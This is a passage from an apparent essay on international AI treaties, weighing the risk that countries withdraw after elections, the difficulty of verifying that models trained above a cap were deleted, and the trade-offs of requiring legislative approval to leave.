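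The risk adds up over a long agreement. If each inauguration brings a 30 percent chance of withdrawal, an agreement has a 17 percent chance of surviving five of them (0.7⁵). Scher and colleagues think their agreement might have to last for decades. China has no contested elections, so other governments would have fewer dates to worry about, but its leaders could change course with less public warning.

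If a country leaves the Paris Agreement, a later government can undo much of the damage by rejoining, as Biden did after the United States had been out for 107 days. Rejoining an AI treaty would not remove the models a country had trained while outside it. If a country left for four years and trained a model far above the cap, its next government could promise to delete the model, but other states could not easily confirm that no copies remained.

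A legislature could make it harder to leave an agreement by requiring its own approval, as the US Congress has done for NATO. Other parties would then have less reason to fear that a single election would lead to withdrawal. But the country would also respond more slowly to a rival outside the agreement, since a vote in Congress could easily take longer than the four months in which the fastest builders have completed a data centre.
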